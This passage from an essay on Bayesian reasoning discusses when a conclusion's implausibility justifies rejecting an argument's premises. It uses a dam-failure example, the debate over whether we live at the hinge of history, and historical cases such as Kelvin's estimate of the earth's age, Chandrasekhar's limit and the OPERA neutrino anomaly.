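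He does not recommend this attitude for everything. He trusts his own judgment on most subjects and mainly distrusts notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also acknowledges that, although people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

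### Suspicion of comfortable conclusions

Any argument could contain an undetected error, including the arguments that make a conclusion seem implausible. The villager believes that her dam will hold because such dams seldom fail. She might have misremembered the failure rate, or her dam might differ from the others in some way she doesn't know about. If she doubts the engineer's argument because arguments in general are unreliable, she has to doubt her own for the same reason.

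Suppose the water company publishes a calculation that the dam has a one in a million chance of failing within ten years. The villager thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation contains a serious error, in which case she would return to her prior of 0.01. Her credence in a failure should then be about one in ten thousand, 100 times the company's figure. Suppose also that, after taking account of how strange the engineer's conclusion is, she gives his argument a 30 per cent chance of being unsound. If it is sound, the dam will certainly fail, so her credence should be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Allowing for error therefore gives her a higher probability of failure than the company calculated and a lower one than the engineer did. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry, and say they discuss only upward corrections because they are interested in risks that someone has calculated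 to be tiny.

In both cases, suspicion moves the villager towards what she would have believed without the argument, but not past it. If the engineer is unreliable in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, *C* keeps its prior of 0.01. An argument becomes evidence against its own conclusion only if its author is worse than random, as when a used-car dealer praises the car he most wants to get rid of. A suspicious person therefore still needs to defend her prior, because if it came from another unchecked argument, she has replaced one doubtful argument with another.

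She can treat the two sides differently if she has a specific reason to think one side makes more mistakes. For example, the engineer might earn his living repairing dams. But the water company would have to pay for the repairs, so it has a motive to find that none are necessary. Ord and colleagues mention that people who support a project are tempted to find it safe and protesters are tempted to find it dangerous.

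Some critics object that the reasoning in "Probing the Improbable" would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. The paper replies that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. It also accepts that its own argument might be wrong. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that the true figure is one in a million raises the estimate to about one in ten million. MacIver also acknowledges that his post argues for something his readers probably don't believe, and tells them that it should not change their minds very much.

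### Checking the argument

Undetected errors become less likely as people look for them. The most effective check is for someone else to reach the same conclusion in a different way. If a second engineer who has not seen the first one's work also asserts *C*, and the villager trusted him equally at the start, her credences change like this:

| Independent engineers who assert *C* | Trust in the first engineer | Credence in *C* |
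|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Two unreliable engineers would seldom make the same assertion by chance, so the second engineer's agreement restores most of the trust that the first one lost. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that experimental participants' trust fell and recovered in the same way, then fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background. If the second engineer simply read the first one's report and agreed, he may have repeated its mistakes, so the villager's credence should stay much closer to 0.18.

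Independent agreement can even be more convincing when the claim is less likely to begin with. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony* (2003). Suppose two independent witnesses, each with a 0.8 chance of being reliable, name the same suspect, and an unreliable witness picks a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, the probability that the person they name is guilty is 0.988. It rises to over 0.999 with a hundred suspects, because two random guesses would then rarely match.

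A single author can also offer independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three. The first is that any black holes the collider produced would quickly evaporate. The second is that if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones in nature. The third is that black holes that neither evaporated nor kept their charge would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail only once in a million cases. This figure would be far too low if they all relied on a mistaken theory.

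Reviewing the same argument again also helps, but less. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors that undermine a central claim into peer-reviewed papers and asked language models to find them. GPT-5, the best model tested, found 39 per cent of the errors when it could list ten suspicious passages. Newer models may well do better. If a reviewer with this success rate finds nothing wrong with the engineer's argument, and such reviewers never object to a sound one, the villager's credence in *C* should rise from 0.18 to about 0.25. If five such reviewers found nothing, and each missed errors independently of the others, it should rise to about 0.71, but in practice the errors that one reviewer misses are often hard for the others to find too.

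Mathematicians can go further by translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that a proof checked this way is much more likely to be correct but not certain to be, since the translation may be subtly wrong and AI systems have found bugs in proof checkers that let false proofs through. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes how Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and how experts soon found mistakes in the translations. Even a perfect formal check of an argument about a dam would not test its premises, which a surveyor would still have to investigate.

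Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting the experts into two teams, one that tries to assess the risk objectively and one that tries to show that the risk is real, and having them criticise each other repeatedly. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Once capable people with opposing motives have looked hard for a mistake and others have derived the result independently, a listener who still appeals to an unknown error should be able to explain why all of them would have missed it.

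The villager can rely on experts who reject the engineer's argument once they have examined it. If they rejected it only because they found the conclusion incredible, she has learned their prior probability for the conclusion, but nobody has yet looked for the mistake in the argument.

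## Where a conclusion's low probability comes from

If the experts rejected the engineer's argument because they found its conclusion incredible, the villager needs to know why they found it incredible. The three responses to the engineer differ mainly in how much they trust the low prior probability that the dam will fail, and the number alone does not show how well supported that prior is.

### What a low prior can rest on

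The best-understood low priors come from observed frequencies. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, puts the annual risk of an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million. The villager's 0.02 was also a frequency, since about one sound dam in fifty fails within ten years.

The firmness of a credence is how little new evidence would move it, and two people can hold the same credence with very different firmness. Suppose one engineer gives a type of dam a 0.02 chance of failing because 20 out of 1,000 failed, and another gives it the same chance because 1 out of 50 failed. Both then learn that 3 out of another 10 failed. If they add the new cases to the old ones, the first moves to 23/1,010, or about 0.023, and the second to 4/60, or about 0.067. But a credence that is firm against one kind of evidence may not be firm against another. Either engineer would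 abandon 0.02 on seeing a large crack, just as astronomers would abandon a credence of one in a hundred million if they found an asteroid heading for the earth.

A conclusion's low probability has firmer support when it comes from a well-tested theory. Suppose an inventor argues from careful-looking measurements that his machine puts out more energy than it takes in. Physicists reject this because it would violate the law of conservation of energy, which applies whatever the machine contains. Details about the machine therefore hardly change how likely they think his claim is. To persuade them, he would need evidence against the law itself, such as several working machines that independent laboratories had tested.

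Someone with neither a frequency nor a theory to go on may use a general principle for assigning priors, such as the Principle of Indifference. The resulting credence is only as well supported as the principle and the choice of which list of possibilities to apply it to.

A conclusion can also seem improbable just because it is unfamiliar. A villager who has never heard of a dam failing might find the idea absurd. An explanation of how dams fail could remove this impression, even without evidence about her own dam. She can find the source of her doubt by asking what would change her mind.

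### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", because whether humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy depends on the next few centuries. MacAskill describes two views that could support this. The Time of Perils view is that humans have gained the power to destroy themselves before gaining the wisdom to avoid it. The Value Lock-In view is that a new technology, most likely AI more intelligent than humans, will soon allow someone to set the values that govern the rest of history.

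MacAskill asks whether altruists should spend their money now or invest it for later use. At a real return of 5 per cent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the case for waiting is strong unless present opportunities are exceptional. He therefore measures people's influence by the expected good they can do by directly spending a unit of resources. He assesses the claim that we are among the most influential, say the top million, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

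He sets a prior for this using the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if she were equally likely to be anyone in her world. If *m* out of *n* people have some property, her prior for having it should be *m*/*n*. For example, a Scot's prior for being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland should be 100 in 5.4 million. If humans settle 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people as the earth, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior for being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in a hundred million.

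MacAskill adds that the claim that our own time is the most important is "fishy" as well as unlikely. A properly shuffled pack of cards is as likely to be in perfect order as in any particular jumbled order, but only the perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, bad reasoning could easily lead people to think their own time is the most important. Present events are more vivid to them than past or future ones, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. The statesman Li Si made a similar claim in ancient China, when he urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

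The evidence would therefore have to be very strong. Its strength is measured by its Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Raising a prior of one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a factor of about 10 million, and raising a prior of one in a million trillion to the same level requires about a hundred thousand trillion. MacAskill thinks the arguments for the two views cannot come close to providing such factors, because they are informal and outside critics have barely examined them. If a chain of reasoning concludes that we live at the most influential time, he says, it is more likely that the reasoning has gone wrong than that the conclusion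 is true. By modus tollens, he argues, someone who cannot accept this conclusion must reject Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of superintelligent AI, which holds that the arrival of such AI settles the whole future.

### If the future might be short

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is assessing a different claim from Parfit's. For Parfit, the present is critical because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity will survive for a very long time. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

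Mogensen considers a repair, on which the expected number of future people is astronomical but the actual number might be small. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. For each possible population *n*, the self-sampling assumption gives a prior of 1/*n* for being among the million most influential of them. The overall prior is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each *n*. This is E(1/*N*) rather than 1/E(*N*), where E stands for the expected value.

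Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, and a 90 per cent chance of a trillion trillion people. In millions, these populations are 7,700 and 10¹⁸.

- 1/E(*N*) is about 1/(0.9 × 10¹⁸), or roughly one in a million trillion.
- E(1/*N*) is about 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000.

The second figure is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. The long future dominates the first average and the short one dominates the second.

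Mogensen finds the mistaken formula in an earlier draft of MacAskill's argument, not in the chapter. That draft, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), estimates a million expected centuries to come and takes one in a million as the prior probability that the present century is the most influential. MacAskill later corrected this, saying he had meant the joint claim that our century is the most influential and that the future is enormous. The prior for that claim remains tiny, because the whole increase in Mogensen's example comes from the possibility that the future is short.

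But the tiny prior of MacAskill's joint claim cannot count against an argument that humanity will soon go extinct, because that argument does not entail the joint claim. The prior does count against Parfit's view that, if humanity survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Someone who accepts this conditional and thinks humanity has at least a 10 per cent chance of a vast future must give the joint claim a probability of at least 0.1. She could keep that probability near one in a million trillion by rejecting the conditional or by becoming practically certain that there will be no vast future, but MacAskill's prior does not determine which she should do.

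### The surprise of being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that most of the surprise is in finding ourselves so early in history, and that early people could well be influential. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If a trillion trillion people will ever be born, self-sampling gives us a one in ten trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. If the million most influential people all belong to this early group, the prior for being one of them, given that we are early, is one in 100,000. Of the eighteen orders of magnitude in MacAskill's figure, thirteen therefore come from being early and five from being influential.

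We know how many people came before us, so if the future is vast, we are certainly early. Someone who finds this too surprising to believe should doubt that the future is vast, or even suspect, as Shlegeris suggests, that she lives in a simulation of an early period. She has much less reason to doubt that early people are influential. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can only happen once, and if it happens early, it removes later opportunities. Once humans have spread over many stars, no single disaster could easily reach them all.

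MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks that our living on a single planet and the present rate of economic growth, which cannot last, should both greatly raise our credence that we are especially influential. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10¹⁹ times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. He says that anyone who gives even a 10 per cent chance to the most influential time falling in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10 per cent chance to our being in the most influential 10,000 years. Spreading that 10 per cent evenly over the 10,000 years gives each century a chance of one in a thousand, even though the earth may remain habitable for ten million centuries.

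MacAskill still expects later people to be more influential, because influence has grown with knowledge. His example is an educated European in 1600, who believed in werewolves, had never heard of most threats to humanity and would have done better to pass money on to us. Mogensen replies that this argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. Spreading good values, for example, seems to count as spending in one place and investing in another. He adds that the argument implies we are more influential than everyone before us. By self-sampling, the prior for being among the million most influential of the 100 billion people born so far is at most one in 100,000. MacAskill accepts that we are this influential on the basis of a few informal observations about history, so he cannot think that informal arguments are always too weak to overcome a prior that low.

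### Which claim and which reference class

Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Probing the Improbable", proposed a different prior in the discussion of MacAskill's 2019 post. He considers a decisive event that can happen only once, such as extinction or a lock-in of values. If it has not happened in *n* periods, and its chance per period could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next period. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to measure time by the number of lives lived. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a variant of the rule he favours.

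MacAskill replied that he felt as if Ord were pulling a rabbit out of a hat. The result depends on when the count starts. The rule gives 1 in 4.5 if the count starts at the industrial revolution, about 2.5 centuries ago, but about 1 in 25,000 if it starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, roughly 25,000 centuries ago. Under the rule, the first person who ever lived should also have given herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord answered that he would not use it for superlatives like strength, where one person's success does not prevent anyone else's. He also admitted that the rule gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a decisive event, which counts against it.

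The priors in this dispute range from practically zero to one in ten:

| Claim | Assumption | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people ever | A trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion |
| We are among the million most influential people ever | A hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million |
| We are among the million most influential people from now on | 10% chance that this generation is the last | At least 1 in 77,000 |
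| A one-off decisive event will happen this century | None in the past 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2,002 |
| A one-off decisive event will happen this century | Time measured in lives lived | About 1 in 20 |
| This century is the most influential from now on | 10% chance that this century is the last | At least 1 in 10 |

Most of these figures can be true together because they apply to different claims, even though all the claims sound like ways of saying that we live at a special time. Anyone who rejects premises because of their conclusion must use the prior for the exact claim those premises entail. Priors for related claims must also be consistent. If humanity goes extinct this century, then this century is automatically the most influential of those remaining, so nobody can coherently give 10 per cent to extinction this century and one in a million to this century being the most influential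 from now on. Ord thought it suspicious that a prior about influence should nearly rule out extinction or lock-in within the next century.

The fourth and fifth rows have different answers to the same question because they use different reference classes, the sets of cases from which a prior comes. The villager also has to choose a reference class. Suppose that within ten years, 1 in 50 dams fail overall, compared with 1 in 200 concrete dams and 1 in 10 dams over sixty years old. The records also include four old concrete dams on ground like hers, and one of them failed. This narrowest class resembles her dam most closely, but one failure among four dams supports only a very soft credence.

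The rules of probability do not determine which class she should use, but she can check how much the choice matters. If the engineer's premises start with a probability of 0.9 and are independent of the conclusion, their probability stays above 0.5 only if the conclusion's starting probability is above about 0.11. Three of her four classes give a starting probability below 0.11, and the class of four dams gives one above it. She therefore has some reason to doubt the premises, but that reason would be weaker if the larger classes had also given probabilities on both sides of 0.11.

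### Unlikely things that people believe every day

A very low prior is easy to overcome with the right evidence. Xu, in *Strong evidence is common*, recalls telling someone that his name was Mark Xu. The prior odds that this was his name were at best one to a million, but afterwards the listener would probably have accepted odds of 20 to 1 that his driving licence said so. His statement therefore had a Bayes factor of about 20 million, twice the factor MacAskill said was needed to get from one in a hundred million to one in ten.

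When someone states their name, that is strong evidence that it is their name, because people rarely lie about their names and a liar would have many other names to choose from. *Weak Evidence is Common* warns that such cases mostly involve honest sources and claims with tiny prior probabilities. If someone asks ChatGPT to check a complicated, unclear technical claim and it answers "correct", this is little evidence that the claim is true.

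The strength of an argument for a surprising conclusion likewise depends on how often such arguments appear when the conclusion is false. In 2019, MacAskill estimated this for the claim that we live at the hinge of history, the most influential time. He assumed that people living at that time would certainly see apparent evidence of it, and that people at other times would see such evidence about 1 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent figure would be right if such evidence had appeared in just one of the past hundred centuries, which he thought a cautious guess given the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and two world wars. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000.

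This estimate treats all impressive-looking evidence alike. Nobody during the Reformation could point to weapons capable of killing much of humanity, so describing the present evidence more exactly might give a much lower rate of false alarms. But every century has had features that no earlier century had, and such features lower the rate only if they bear on whether the time is decisive.

### A low prior that was not firm

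MacAskill's own credence in 2019, after weighing everything, was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and he called it "very unstable". He has since changed his mind about how to reason about such matters. Speaking to 80,000 Hours about *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he said he had been informally comparing forecasts from broad historical trends with forecasts from detailed models of how particular things work. The detailed models had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI, though he wished he had made the comparison more formally. He also thought the evidence about AI had become far better, and that the coming years were special because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, do not share many of his views.

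A few successful forecasts can change someone's mind, even though their Bayes factor is not 10 million, if she was unsure which prior was right. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the right prior for some claim is one in a hundred million and 10 per cent confident that it is one in twenty. Her overall credence is the weighted average, about one in 200, nearly all of which comes from the higher figure. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 then raises it to about one in three. Had she been certain of the lower figure, the same evidence would have raised it only to one in a million. Ord used this point against MacAskill, but conceded that it is weaker if she chose her weights before considering that no decisive event has happened yet, since the absence of such an event counts against Ord's prior.

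### Possibilities that nobody has considered

The tenant with the electricity meter divided all her credence among four combinations of right and wrong readings. If the electricity company had replaced her meter in March with a used one that already showed a high number, she would have read both dials correctly even though the flat had used very little electricity. She had never thought of this possibility, so she had not judged it improbable.

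She cannot use conditionalization to set her credence in a replacement meter as the explanation, because that rule never adds a possibility. Once a neighbour mentions replacement meters, she has to choose a credence for this explanation, perhaps by asking how often companies replace meters, and take it from the other four explanations. Even if she had reserved a credence of 0.05 for explanations she had not thought of, she would still have had to decide how much of it to give to this one.

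The same thing happens when an argument introduces a conclusion its listeners have never considered. MacAskill says that nobody in 1600 knew about the risk of an asteroid collision, so nobody had a settled prior for it. He also suspects that if the most influential time is still to come, it will probably be for reasons we have not thought of. Someone who gives such a conclusion a low probability on first hearing it is making a quick estimate, which may reflect only unfamiliarity. They should work out what supports that estimate before using it against premises that have evidence behind them. Not every novel claim is credible, though, since people can invent false claims without limit, and a detailed one still needs a reason in its favour.

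### A range of probabilities

Sometimes the evidence does not support any single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Between one and four of the six faces must therefore have stars. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, meaning 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Someone who has to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star, but that number does not show that she has yet to see the other three.

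Lohn shows that a single probability can hide how much evidence is behind it. An expert who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.25 might have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for and 0.75 against. She might also have almost no evidence, with a weight of 0.001 for, 0.003 against, and the remaining 0.996 assigned to ignorance. The ratio of for to against is the same, but the Plausibility of the catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn thinks ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about extreme risks from AI. He warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts conflict, though they are for the die.

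A range of priors for the conclusion weakens modus tollens if some values in it would make the premises probably false and others would not. Suppose the villager can say only that her prior for the dam failing is between 0.01 and 0.30. Her initial credence in the engineer's premises is 0.9, and she treats them as independent of the conclusion. When she sees that they entail a failure, her credence in them falls to 0.08 at the bottom of the range but only to 0.73 at the top, so she cannot say whether they are probably false. If her range had been 0.001 to 0.05, her credence in the premises would have fallen to 0.31 or lower at every value, and she could have rejected the argument without choosing a number.

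A Bayesian who insists on precise credences can reply by averaging over the range. If she treats all the values as equally likely, her prior is 0.155 and her credence in the premises is 0.58. This credence is coherent and she can act on it, but it is not firm. If better records showed that the failure rate was 0.01, it would drop to 0.08, even though nobody had learned anything new about the crack.

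## How judgments of implausibility have fared

The villager cannot find out today whether she was right to doubt the engineer. In some older disputes, later evidence showed whether the conclusion was true and which premise, if any, was false.

### Kelvin and the age of the earth

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the earth was between about 24 and 400 million years old. He assumed that it began as molten rock at about 3,900 °C, turned solid, and then lost heat only by conduction. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) compares this to putting a roast turkey in a freezer. The cold outer layer thickens over time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth as the planet ages. If *T* is the initial temperature, *κ* measures how fast heat spreads through rock, and *G* is today's rise in temperature per metre of depth, the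 age is

*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²)

Kelvin took *G* to be 0.036 °C per metre. With *κ* at about 37 square metres a year, the formula gives about 100 million years. Doubling *G* would cut this to 25 million, so uncertainty about the gradient explains much of his wide range.

Kelvin also calculated that the sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years if gravity had supplied its energy. The agreement between this result and his estimate of the earth's age made him more confident of both. By 1897 he had reduced his estimate for the earth to between 20 and 40 million years, and the physicist Peter Tait allowed less than 10 million.

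Some geologists rejected physicists' limits on geological time from the start. Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin in 1867 that geological history had taken more than ten billion years, and that he himself could not understand the physicists' reasons for thinking otherwise. *Geological Time*, a review from 1869, quotes an eminent geologist who would accept no mathematical result that conflicted with geology.

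Others thought that 100 million years might be enough. In his *Anniversary Address of the President* (1869) to the Geological Society, the biologist Thomas Huxley assumed a total thickness of 100,000 feet for the rock layers that contain traces of life. To form in 100 million years, they would have had to build up by only 1/83 of an inch a year, and he did not think anyone could show that this was too fast. Most of the opposition came later, as the physicists kept lowering their figures.

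Geikie's *Address to the Geological Section* (1899) based the geologists' case on the rates at which land wears away, sediment builds up and species change. Physicists replied that these processes must have been faster when the earth had more energy. Geikie answered that the rocks showed no sign of this. In the Torridon Sandstone, one of the oldest sediments in Britain, gentle water had rounded the pebbles and rippled the sand just as it does on lake shores today. The geologists could therefore doubt Kelvin's conclusion on evidence that did not depend on first rejecting his premises.

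However, this evidence was less varied than it looked. Huxley pointed out that biologists had no independent way to measure time. Their reason for believing that species changed slowly was that fossils persisted through layers that geologists said had taken a long time to form. Anyone who counted slow evolution as separate support for an old earth was counting much of the geological evidence twice.

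Several critics looked for the false premise. In 1877 the geologist James Croll argued that physicists had ruled out other sources of solar heat only because they could not think of any (Burchfield 1975, *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*). From 1881 the clergyman and geophysicist Osmond Fisher argued that the earth had a fluid layer beneath a thin crust, which would invalidate Kelvin's calculation. Others accepted bad theories because they wanted to escape the conclusion. Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection, praised a book that in effect described the sun as a perpetual motion machine.

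John Perry, an engineer and once Kelvin's assistant, published the decisive criticism in 1895. He showed that if heat moves much more easily deep in the earth than near the surface, the interior keeps supplying heat and the gradient stays steep for far longer. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-mixed fluid, the measured gradient would fit any age up to two or three billion years. American Scientist says that nobody had seriously examined Kelvin's reasoning before 1895, but Croll and Fisher had.

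In *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin replied that Perry's case depended chiefly on the assumption that hotter rock conducts heat better, and that there was no ground for this. *On the Age of the World*, another 1895 article, agreed that new experiments left the assumption almost certainly unsupported. But this objection did not answer Perry's argument about a fluid interior. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the earth was as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be rigid for short periods and still flow over a billion years. He alluded to one of Kelvin's own demonstrations, in which bullets took months to sink through cobbler's wax.

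The earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Perry had found the main error in Kelvin's calculation. Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which is often blamed, made little difference, because conduction could have brought heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres in 100 million years, and that layer has about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. Better measurements would not have helped either, since his method still gives between 24 and 96 million years with modern values. His estimates for the earth and the sun agreed by coincidence. The one for the sun failed for a different reason, which Croll had half foreseen: the sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion.

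The geologists were right to suspect a false premise. Their evidence showed that 20 million years was too short, but it was not good enough to establish the earth's actual age. Geikie thought 100 million years would be enough for the whole rock record, although he was willing to allow more if the study of fossils required it.

A century earlier, the geologists' own conclusion that the earth was ancient had seemed incredible. James Hutton complained in the 1790s that "after allowing all the parts, the whole will be denied", only because people were unwilling to accept so much time. Hutton's critics had much less reason to disbelieve him than the geologists later had to doubt Kelvin.

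### Eddington and the collapsing star

A white dwarf is the dense remnant of a star that has run out of fuel. Its electrons resist being squeezed together, and their pressure supports the star against gravity. As a student at Cambridge in the early 1930s, Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar worked out why this support has a limit. Let *M* be the star's mass and *ρ* its density:

- To balance gravity, the pressure at the centre must be proportional to *M*^(2/3) × *ρ*^(4/3).
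- If the electrons move slowly, their pressure is proportional to *ρ*^(5/3). When the star contracts, the pressure grows faster than gravity requires, so the star settles at a smaller size.
- If the electrons move at close to the speed of light, their pressure is proportional only to *ρ*^(4/3). Contraction then raises the pressure and the requirement by the same factor, so a star that is too heavy to balance can never catch up by contracting.

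The heaviest possible white dwarf has about 1.44 times the mass of the sun. Chandrasekhar's argument seemed to imply that a heavier star would collapse without limit after using up its fuel.

Arthur Eddington, Britain's most celebrated astronomer, attacked this conclusion at a meeting in 1935, immediately after Chandrasekhar presented it. Universe Today quotes him as saying that some law of nature ought to stop a star "behaving in this absurd way". Shankar's *The Indian Physicist who ‘Created’ a Black Hole* reports that Eddington also claimed Chandrasekhar had misused quantum mechanics. The premise he doubted was the formula for fast electrons, which combines quantum mechanics with special relativity.

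Eddington had no observation of a star that contradicted the formula, and astronomers at the time could not test it against his alternative by observing white dwarfs. MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute* describes his "fundamental theory", an attempt to find simple numerical relations between the constants of physics, which he came to regard as his greatest achievement. He would have had to give it up if he had accepted Chandrasekhar's result. Having this to lose would have counted against him under McPherson's test of whether something other than a belief's truth could explain why someone holds it.

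Eddington also had a better premise to doubt, which was that a heavy star would still exceed the limit when its fuel ran out. The argument for collapse depends on it. Chandrasekhar suggested in 1935 that heavy stars would shed mass until they fell below the limit. Eddington acknowledged that such accidents might save a star, but said he wanted more protection than that. Most stars that start out above the limit do lose enough mass to end as white dwarfs, so by questioning this premise he could have avoided the collapse in most cases without rejecting any sound physics.

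The formula was correct. Some stars remain too heavy to become white dwarfs, and astronomers have observed the neutron stars and black holes they leave behind. Chandrasekhar shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1983. Physics Today's *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington* mentions that Wilhelm Anderson and Edmund Stoner had independently done work implying a limiting mass before Chandrasekhar calculated its exact value. Their agreement made a mathematical error less likely, but it did not answer Eddington's objection, because all three had applied relativity to the electrons.

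### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists at CERN, near Geneva, sent a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. If the team had measured both the distance and the time correctly, the neutrinos had travelled faster than light by about one part in 40,000.

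The result was six times its stated uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. Random variation alone would produce a discrepancy that large only about once in a billion trials. But this figure assumes that the team had identified every source of error, and, as Ord and colleagues argued about calculated risks, the chance of a mistake in the analysis is usually far higher than that.

Most physicists did not believe that the neutrinos had broken the limit set by special relativity, which had passed a century of tests. They also had direct evidence from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the earth a few hours before its light. Physicists would expect that gap, since the light takes longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. They had much less energy than OPERA's, so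 it remained possible that only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light. But the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that energetic neutrinos travelling that fast would lose much of their energy on the way to Italy, and detectors at Gran Sasso found no sign of this loss.

The sceptics suspected the measurement, though they could not say what was wrong with it. The OPERA team had found no error either and asked other physicists to examine the result. In November the team repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same result. This ruled out a mistake about when each neutrino left, but not a fault in the timing equipment, which both experiments used.

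The team found the fault early in 2012. A badly connected optical cable had made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too early, and a clock running slightly fast had offset about 15 nanoseconds of this error. After correction, the neutrinos' measured lead over light was 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the uncertainty. Other detectors at Gran Sasso also found no difference from the speed of light.

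These sceptics, like the listener who rejects the prediction that the moon will hit the earth, had strong and varied evidence about the conclusion, so they could reject the argument before anyone found the mistake. The geologists had weaker evidence of this kind, and Eddington had hardly any. This fits the view that disbelief is only as justified as the evidence behind it, but three cases cannot establish that view. People retell these cases because somebody famous was wrong or the claim was spectacular. People seldom record the many times a scientist gets an odd reading, fixes a loose cable and carries on, so the cases show that sceptics can be right or wrong about an incredible conclusion, but not how often they are right.

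### Surprising findings and replication

Researchers can estimate how often judgments of implausibility are right by choosing a large set of published findings, rating how surprising each is, and repeating the studies. We would expect surprising findings to replicate less often, because the hypotheses behind them are less likely to be true. Suppose studies detect 80 per cent of real effects and report an effect in 5 per cent of cases where there is none. If half of the hypotheses tested are true, 94 per cent of the positive results will be correct. If one in ten is true, this falls to 64 per cent, and if one in a hundred is true, to 14 per cent.

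The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven per cent of the original results were statistically significant, compared with 36 per cent of the replication results. Original results that raters found more surprising were less likely to replicate (correlation of about −0.24).

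This relationship is fairly weak. If we split the studies in half by how surprising they were, a correlation of this size would correspond to success rates of roughly 24 per cent in the more surprising half and 48 per cent in the other. Learning that a finding was in the more surprising half would then cut the odds that it replicates by a little less than half. This justifies some extra caution, but not dismissing a finding with strong evidence behind it.

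Even this effect may not be due to surprise alone. Findings with stronger original statistical evidence were also more likely to replicate, and about half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. Surprising findings might do worse partly because they more often come from small studies or certain fields. A failed replication also does not prove the original finding false, since the second study may have missed a real effect.

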